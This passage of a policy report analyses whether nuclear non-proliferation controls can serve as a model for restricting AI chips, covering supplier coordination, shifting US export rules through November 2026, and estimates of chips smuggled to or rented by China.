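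### Is it fair to deny other states the technology?

The NPT lets only five states have nuclear weapons. In return, it recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Bromley and Brockmann (2025), two export-control specialists at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, call this bargain a "delicate balance". States that rejected it have called it unjust. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister later that year, described it as "nuclear apartheid".

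An agreement on chips could provoke the same complaint with more reason, because AI chips are useful in nearly every industry, whereas a country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons. Ansari mentions research that divides much of the world into a "Compute South", which has little influence over how AI develops, and a "Compute Desert", which has almost none. Proposals to control computing have already met accusations of "AI protectionism".

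In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups and attempts to disrupt the AI supply chain. China has an obvious interest in this position, but governments with few chips could easily adopt the same argument. No government has yet had to respond to an offer of chips in return for inspection, so Belfield's expectation that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would resent new conditions is untested.

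In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled fissile raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, attribute the rejection to a belief that the plan would preserve American dominance, and argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If they are right, China would probably see an offer from a coalition of the US and its allies as another Baruch Plan. A US–China coalition would look more like the NPT, which nearly every state joined despite its unequal terms, perhaps because they wanted their neighbours to stay unarmed.

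The suppliers' best reply is to accept the same limits themselves. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would also stop training models above $10^{24}$ FLOP. They could then claim to be protecting everyone from a shared danger. That claim would be hard to believe if they kept building frontier AI while refusing chips to others. Other states could still complain about who runs the system, though not about what it forbids.

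Supervised remote access is another possible reply. It resembles an old proposal for nuclear power, in which one central plant enriches uranium and sends only low-enriched fuel to other countries' reactors. Belfield compares this proposal to a joint AI project that would train models and license them to its members. But a country can't store rented computing in case its supplier cuts it off, as it can with years' worth of reactor fuel.

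Remote access therefore leaves the user more dependent on the supplier than nuclear fuel does, and chips with a remote off switch would have the same drawback. Ansari notes that the IAEA has no power to shut down a country's nuclear plants remotely. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disconnect a country might ease the fear of being cut off, as might putting the data centre in a neutral country.

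The parties could also share the benefits of AI more directly. Hatz describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues called "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of states, set norms for its use and share its benefits with the rest. Belfield's moral reason for sharing is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI. He adds that international agreements often work more like deals, and leaves open what poorer countries could bargain with. One possibility is their help against smuggling, since chips can pass through countries that make none and the coalition needs cooperation from governments that control busy ports.

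### What carries over

| Part of the nuclear model | Position with AI chips | Effect on control | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint refusal by suppliers | Far fewer makers, some of them indispensable | Easier for tools and new chips, not for resale | Yes |
| Conditions on use and re-export | Suppliers can write them into sales now | About the same | Yes |
| Supply only after inspection | No inspection agency exists | Harder | In changed form: inspectors must check what chips compute |
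| Finding secret facilities | Large data centres use a lot of power, small clusters don't | Easier for large sites, harder for small ones | In changed form |
| Separating dangerous goods from civilian trade | Millions of AI chips a year, nearly all for harmless uses | Harder | In changed form: rules based on chip type and quantity |
| Denial over many years | Chips wear out and become outdated | Easier against a moving frontier, little help with a fixed limit | In changed form |
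| A right to peaceful use | Useful in nearly every industry | Harder | In changed form: remote access and shared benefits |
| Detecting material by its radiation | Chips give off none | Harder | No |
| A stable measure of how much is dangerous | Unknown, and falling as algorithms improve | Harder | No |
| New material needed for every weapon | Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Harder | No |

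## Can the supplier states hold to a common policy?

Nuclear suppliers have a standing group and common guidelines to help them refuse a customer together. Chip suppliers have neither, and since 2022 they have relied on American rules, an unpublished deal among three governments, and American pressure on everyone else.

The nearest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Each member could veto the others' exports of the most sensitive goods. The members had a common enemy, and most of them relied on American military protection. Even so, some of their firms broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The US Congress imposed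 trade sanctions on both companies, and Japan tightened its export law.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no such veto. Its members agree on control lists, but each makes its own licensing decisions. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains why this works badly for AI chips. Every member, including Russia, has to agree before an item goes on a list. Members can usually add items only once a year, and the process can take up to three years, by which time Nvidia has replaced its best chip. The founding document also says the arrangement will not target "any state or group of states", which is hard to reconcile with denying chips to states outside a treaty. Some members avoid the Russian veto by adopting the same controls nationally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

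In January 2023 the United States made a deal with the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make most of the chipmaking tools that the US can't control alone. Rogowsky's *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) describes the deal as a mutual understanding rather than a formal commitment, and the three governments did not publicise its terms. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) summarises the rules that followed: the Netherlands bars ASML from selling EUV machines to China and requires licences for its more advanced DUV immersion machines, while Japan requires licences for 23 categories of tools, whatever the destination. Japan could therefore refuse these tools to any non-party state without first writing a new list.

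The allied rules were looser than the American ones. CSIS cites Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, who noted that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, and that neither country would blacklist Chinese chip firms. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, months before enforcement began in Japan in July and in the Netherlands in September. That June and July, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Treaty negotiations would probably give a future non-party state far longer to stockpile, unless suppliers restricted sales during the talks.

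Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is broader and looser than the 2023 deal. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the following month. The members declare that they will cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The declaration contains no common control list or procedure for refusing a buyer, so a suppliers' group would have to add both.

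### How American rules reach foreign factories

Export law normally covers goods that leave a country, but the American foreign direct product rule also covers some goods that never enter the United States. It applies when a manufacturer uses certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them, and the product is going to a buyer or destination that the rule covers. For example, TSMC uses American machines to make AI chips in Taiwan, so it needs an American licence to ship them to customers in China.

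The United States extended this approach to chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under the extension, a foreign tool can fall under American law if it contains any American chip, and a chip counts as American if its maker used American machines. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip.

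Foreign firms mostly comply because Washington can fine them or cut them off from American suppliers. When the United States applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking orders from the company. Governments also have a reason to cooperate, since Washington exempts countries that adopt similar controls, which lets those governments make their own decisions about their own companies. The 2024 extension of the rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, while South Korea's tools and high-bandwidth memory became subject to American licensing.

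The same power causes resentment, because it lets one government decide what another country's firms may sell and change that decision without consulting anyone. The Carnegie Endowment warns that broad use of the rule would be diplomatically and strategically risky. The rule also gives foreign toolmakers a reason to remove American parts from their machines. Still, it would be useful to a treaty coalition, since the United States could apply it immediately to any state outside the agreement, even if some supplier states had not joined.

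### What allied law allows

Allied governments have fewer legal powers than the United States, but CSIS finds that most can restrict chips and chipmaking tools. The European Union can't impose such controls itself, but its members can for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023. Japan imposed its controls under a 1949 trade law. A lack of legal authority therefore can't fully explain why these governments have been slow to act.

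US allies find it harder to restrict particular buyers and uses. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military activities, and the EU has no such list outside its sanctions. Allied rules on how buyers use goods have similar limits. In 2022 the United States decided that helping China make advanced chips could count as supporting weapons of mass destruction, but its allies do not accept that interpretation. An allied government that wanted to block chip exports because a buyer might train a dangerous AI model would probably need a new law. An AI treaty could make such a law easier to pass, since most allied export systems grew out of international agreements.

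Companies can also avoid export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of several chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. A supplier in a treaty state could likewise move production to a non-party state unless the treaty covered its foreign factories.

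American legislators want to close the remaining gaps in allied tool controls. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the United States extended the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The act would also ban sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China, including fabs that make older kinds of chips.

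The bill's sponsors present this partly as a matter of fair competition, complaining that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their allied competitors, which "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). CNAS (2026) expects allied coordination to be the hardest part, because the bill would also affect countries such as Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and comes after a difficult period in their trade relations with Washington. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls aligning allied controls in this way politically ambitious and unclear in how it would work. The Dutch government has rejected the bill, which suggests that a deadline may produce resistance as easily as agreement.

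### How constant has American policy been?

Allies are more likely to accept lost sales if they expect the United States to keep its own restrictions. The table draws mainly on Rogowsky up to September 2025 and on the American rules after that.

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts AI chips and chipmaking tools for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers chips designed to fall just below the limits | Tighter |
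| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, more foreign-made tools and 140 companies | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule and new checks for foundries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Abandons the AI Diffusion Rule, but restricts chip design software | Mixed |
| July 2025 | Lifts the software restriction | Looser |
| August 2025 | Approves H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Looser |
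| September 2025 | Extends restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends the ownership rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opens a route for H200 sales to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and adds licences for five countries | Tighter |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of these measures, close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, arms-embargoed states such as China could not buy them, and most other countries faced limits. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025–27, which a country could double by signing an agreement with Washington. A company could buy about 1,700 a year without a licence. India, Israel and other partners complained about being left out of the favoured group.

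The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took eighteen months to repeal it formally. In the meantime, exporters couldn't be sure which provisions still applied. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (Hogan Lovells, 2026) reports that the bureau had to confirm in May 2026 that an older restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries remained in force. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, added to the confusion.

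The H200 policy was a more direct reversal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for sales to China with case-by-case review. The exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a given chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply.

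An independent laboratory in the United States has to test each shipment of H200 chips to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25% fee as a tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, although Beijing has reportedly approved only some imports and tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. They also find it unclear whether Washington wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or only influence how it develops.

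That uncertainty makes allied cooperation harder to justify. A Dutch minister can't easily explain why ASML should give up sales to slow Chinese chipmaking while the United States collects a tariff on chips sold to Chinese AI developers. An AI treaty would define the controls' purpose, but it couldn't guarantee that a later American government would stay in it.

### The rule of November 2026

The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires, but it covers ordinary AI chips.

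The main purpose of the US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad. The bureau said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule regulates the chips instead of the rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies from China or other arms-embargoed states. Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

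Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, counted across data centres that work as a unit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}$$

At a realistic speed, 760 H100s would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 38 days. The chip threshold may hold back a company that wants to train frontier models, but a coalition enforcing that treaty would need a much lower threshold.

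The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting above the threshold to Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the US government thinks the chips are likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. A Singaporean cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city doesn't need, even though Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration less than a year before the rule. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and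 tighter chip licensing.

The last major change affects foundries and the firms that package chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips. They could overcome the presumption if the designer or packager was approved, or if the designer met set criteria. The new rule removes some of these options for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips, to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies. Lee (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports fears that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which used a fast track for orders from designers in third countries.

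The rule's origin suggests disagreement within the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow had never seen this before, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) links the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department over reports that it had ignored smuggling.

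### What pulls the suppliers apart

Suppliers lose money when they refuse a customer. Rogowsky reports that ASML earned about 15% of its revenue in China around the time of the 2023 deal. A government has more reason to accept such a loss if its refusal keeps the product from the buyer, as the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines does. If Japan refuses to sell a tool that an American firm also makes, it loses the sale and gains no security unless the United States refuses as well. Supplier states whose products can be replaced therefore need reliable promises from one another. The 2023 deal, whose terms were not published, gave them few such promises.

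Governments also disagree about what the danger is. American officials regard advanced AI in China as a military threat even when the buyer is a private company. Many allied governments see China as a difficult trading partner, and their laws reserve the strictest controls for weapons. A treaty based on fear of superintelligence would require them to agree on a danger that does not depend on which country builds the system. That might be easier for governments that don't want to take sides between Washington and Beijing.

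Controls lose credibility when governments trade them for concessions. In late May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. About five weeks later it lifted the restriction after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. A state denied chips could reasonably conclude that it should find something the suppliers need and threaten to withhold it.

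China has a lot to withhold, since it refines nearly all of the world's gallium, used in radio and power chips, and much of its germanium, used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It later suspended the ban as part of a truce. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, and that China had threatened countermeasures over the new American rule.

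Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day that rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that officials in Beijing attribute the latest restrictions to divisions inside the American administration, which gives them a reason to appeal to Trump personally. A state denied chips can use such an appeal to weaken the controls without persuading the officials who wrote them.

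Retaliation is especially hard on a small supplier. Rogowsky notes that Dutch officials feared the Netherlands would be the sole target if it were the only EU country openly restricting China, so they pressed for a common European policy. A coalition could reduce the risk by sharing mineral stockpiles and compensating members that lost trade. New refineries would also help, but they would take years to build.

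Retaliation through critical minerals is mainly a problem for a coalition of the US and its allies that excludes China, the largest source of those minerals. If China joined the US in a coalition, the coalition could threaten to withhold minerals as well as chips, and most states outside it couldn't retaliate on the scale that China could.

### What if a supplier state stayed outside?

A supplier could stay out of a treaty and still follow its export rules. Taiwan probably would do this, and France did it in the nuclear trade before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A chip coalition could set up a separate suppliers' group for governments that would deny chips to others but wouldn't accept limits on their own AI.

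A supplier that also rejected the export rules would be a more serious problem. The Netherlands, for example, could then sell EUV machines to any state with the money and engineers to use them. The United States and Germany could stop ASML from making more by withholding parts, but they would be reluctant because their own chip supply depends on ASML's machines.

South Korea could do more immediate damage. Its high-bandwidth memory would be very valuable to a state that can make logic dies but not enough memory. South Korea could also build frontier AI itself, since it has its own foundry, memory makers and AI developers. Refusing to sell it finished chips would achieve little, so the coalition would have to withhold tools, materials and servicing, and wait for Korean fabs to decline while its own members ran short of memory.

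Japan's leverage comes largely from materials. The United States can easily apply its foreign direct product rule to Japanese machines because they contain chips. It would find it harder to claim authority over wafers and resists, which contain none. Taiwan could make AI chips for almost anyone, but it depends on American support for its defence, so it seems unlikely to defy Washington openly while that support lasts.

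These suppliers would find it much harder to defy a coalition of the United States and China than one of the United States and its allies. China is the largest trading partner of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and the United States helps to protect all four suppliers. A supplier that defied both powers would have no comparable partner left, whereas China could offer a dissatisfied supplier a huge market if it stayed outside the coalition. The Carnegie Endowment warns that if Washington imposed harsh chip limits on its own allies, Japan and the Netherlands might delay new restrictions or reverse existing ones, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. Even a brief reversal could matter, because Chinese fabs would keep the machines they bought during it.

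## How do denied states still get controlled chips, and how many?

Even if every supplier government blocked chip exports to a state, some customers elsewhere would pass their chips on to it. This diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a user or place that its export terms forbid, has probably brought several hundred thousand AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies also rent large numbers of chips in other countries, which American rules mostly allowed until November 2026.

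### Where sellers lose track of their chips

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many pass through several other companies first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual channels. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo install the chips in servers. Some customers buy from these builders, and others buy through resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. The resellers are mostly small firms scattered around the world.

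Each firm in this chain knows its customer but may know little about that customer's customers, and American law gives it only a limited duty to find out. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a resale only if they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips, though they must ask questions when a transaction shows a warning sign. A foreign reseller that sends chips to China breaks American law, but investigators usually need help from its government to see the reseller's records. The trade is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers there can advertise openly.

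Shortening the supply chain would not be enough to prevent diversion. In the two largest alleged diversions, involving Super Micro and a Singaporean company called Megaspeed, the customer bought directly from a server builder or from Nvidia. The sellers knew the customer's name and sent staff to check its premises, but they still couldn't be sure where all the servers had gone.

### Front companies and transit countries

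Many of the American prosecutions describe a company outside China that claims to be the end user and then forwards the goods through one or more other countries. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front. The prosecutors told the court that 400 Nvidia A100s reached China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one containing 50 H200s.

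Sellers' own checks also stop some orders. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with trying to send chips to China through Thailand (Justice Department, *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*). According to Gerut, the group ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but a company's compliance controls blocked the purchase. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

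Other schemes apparently ran for a long time before anyone was arrested. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) cites the October 2026 arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. Investigators reconstructed this case and others like it from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

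C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, used Chinese procurement notices, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three pathways. The first is purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as a small part of a much larger contract. The second is ordinary trade. C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third is companies whose real owners are hard to identify. C4ADS gives the example of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

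The first two totals are much smaller than the estimates of overall smuggling because C4ADS counted only chips named in public documents. Smugglers have a strong incentive to keep chip names out of those documents. The counts are useful mainly as evidence of who buys the chips and which countries the goods pass through.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers built by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that, at the men's direction, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed that it would use them itself, and then had many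 of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance staff did check on the customer. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for the visits by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already shipped to China. They allegedly used the dummies for a company audit in August 2025 and later set some out again for Commerce Department inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

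Only part of this has led to a conviction. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw still denied the charges after that plea (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. They have not charged the company itself. Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what the other two men did or that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

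If the allegations are true, the case shows a weakness that better record-keeping wouldn't fix. The seller's compliance team asked the right questions, but a senior executive at the company was helping to supply false answers.

### Nvidia's admission

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had long maintained that its best chips were not reaching China illegally. Huang said the company follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

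Senators asked mainly about Megaspeed, a cloud company that American officials are investigating. Reporting quoted by Epoch AI says Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang said that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Press accounts differ on whether Huang first heard of possible diversion in 2024 or 2025. The date matters because a seller's liability depends on what it knew, and a year of sales to a customer this size can involve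 tens of thousands of chips.

### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from the cases that became public. The table gives the main estimates. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for CNAS's, which CNAS describes as the range of plausible totals.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
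| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversions | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resales | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's first method starts with a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which adds up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of it. The list could be too high, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It could also be far too low, because it leaves out every scheme that nobody discovered. Epoch AI corrects for both errors, roughly as follows:

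$$\text{chips smuggled} \approx \frac{\text{chips alleged} \times \text{share of them that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

A simplified version of the calculation shows that the total depends most on how much smuggling is reported. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of each range and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if a quarter of smuggling is reported, 190,000 if 80% is, and 1.5 million if 10% is.

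Almost all the width of Epoch AI's interval therefore comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which no one has measured for chips. Epoch AI based its median of 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The comparison is reasonable because catching a repeat offender in any of these crimes tends to expose earlier offences. But a smuggler who deals with foreign shell companies may be harder to catch than a tax evader who files a return every year.

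The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for two American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips annually, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method doesn't depend on prosecutors catching anyone, but it could overcount, because some sellers may advertise chips they don't have and chips traded between dealers may be counted twice. Buyers who avoid the market altogether would make the estimate too low.

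Epoch AI then averages the two results, which produces a narrower interval than either method alone. The narrowing is justified only to the extent that the methods' errors have different causes. Both use some of the same cases and a lot of the same press reporting, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

CNAS's lower figure comes from its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest lots from resellers. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying large quantities and sending some of them on. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

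CNAS's estimate of 140,000 and Epoch AI's of 660,000 differ mostly because CNAS covered only 2024, while Epoch AI also included 2025. Smuggling grew that year, and dealers moved to Nvidia's B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, well inside CNAS's range. The estimates also differ because CNAS counted chips instead of H100-equivalents and assumed a larger share of older, slower A100s.

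The medians agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took CNAS's figure for 2024 and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's model of the resale market. All three would be wrong if the press had a distorted picture of that market. A single discovery can also change an estimate substantially, as when the Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

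If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and roughly 3% of the world's. Their share of useful capacity may be smaller, because Nvidia refuses to service smuggled systems and, according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can keep large clusters of them running. Many buyers also acquire a few hundred chips at a time, which helps a university laboratory more than a company that wants to train a frontier model.

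### Renting chips abroad

At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman also complained about remote access, which lets developers in a denied state use controlled chips without smuggling them in. He cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

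The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Such contracts were lawful as of May 2026, and many run for five to seven years.

ChinaTalk estimates that, at the time of its study, Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its median is higher than those for smuggled chips (452,000), legally imported chips (460,000) and Chinese-made chips (904,000). ChinaTalk added up known and reported projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Malaysia, and then allowed for unreported ones. The result depends heavily on how many unreported projects there are.

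*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported rentals. King calculated the upper figure by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracting chips in China, chips belonging to companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for American AI developers. The result is the most that Chinese customers could conceivably rent, so it is weak evidence of how much they do rent. King thinks the true number is probably near the bottom of the range.

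ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection seems weak, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the customer's distance hardly matters. Alibaba and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia also counts against the objection. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

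A rented chip is much easier to control than a smuggled one. The data centre operator knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and it can disconnect the customer at any time. A smuggled chip has no such operator, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that its seller can't easily trace it or get it back.

Governments, however, have had little access to what the operators know. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. King isn't aware of any provider that gives the figure to the American government. Even operators may not be able to tell who is behind a customer with an unfamiliar name, or whether a job is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Nvidia knows even less when it sells chips to a foreign cloud company, because it has no contract with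 that company's customers.

Disconnecting a customer also comes too late if the customer has already trained a model and downloaded the weights. The customer then loses future computing power but keeps the model. An operator might also resist an order to end a contract with several years left. King calculates that American cloud providers hold about 80% of the world's AI computing power, so a coalition that included the United States would at least have authority over most of the relevant companies.

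### What a smaller state would need

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* concludes that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come close to the American cloud giants. A state that wanted only to exceed a fixed treaty limit would need far fewer. The next table shows how long the chips in some documented or alleged cases would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP at a realistic speed.

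| Case | Status | H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 A100s, Florida | Prosecutors' account | 126 | 230 days |
| 1,776 H100s, Hao Global | Plea agreement | 1,776 | 16 days |
| One dealer's order of H100s | Press report | 2,400 | 12 days |
| Super Micro servers, spring 2025 | Alleged | About 29,000 | 1 day |

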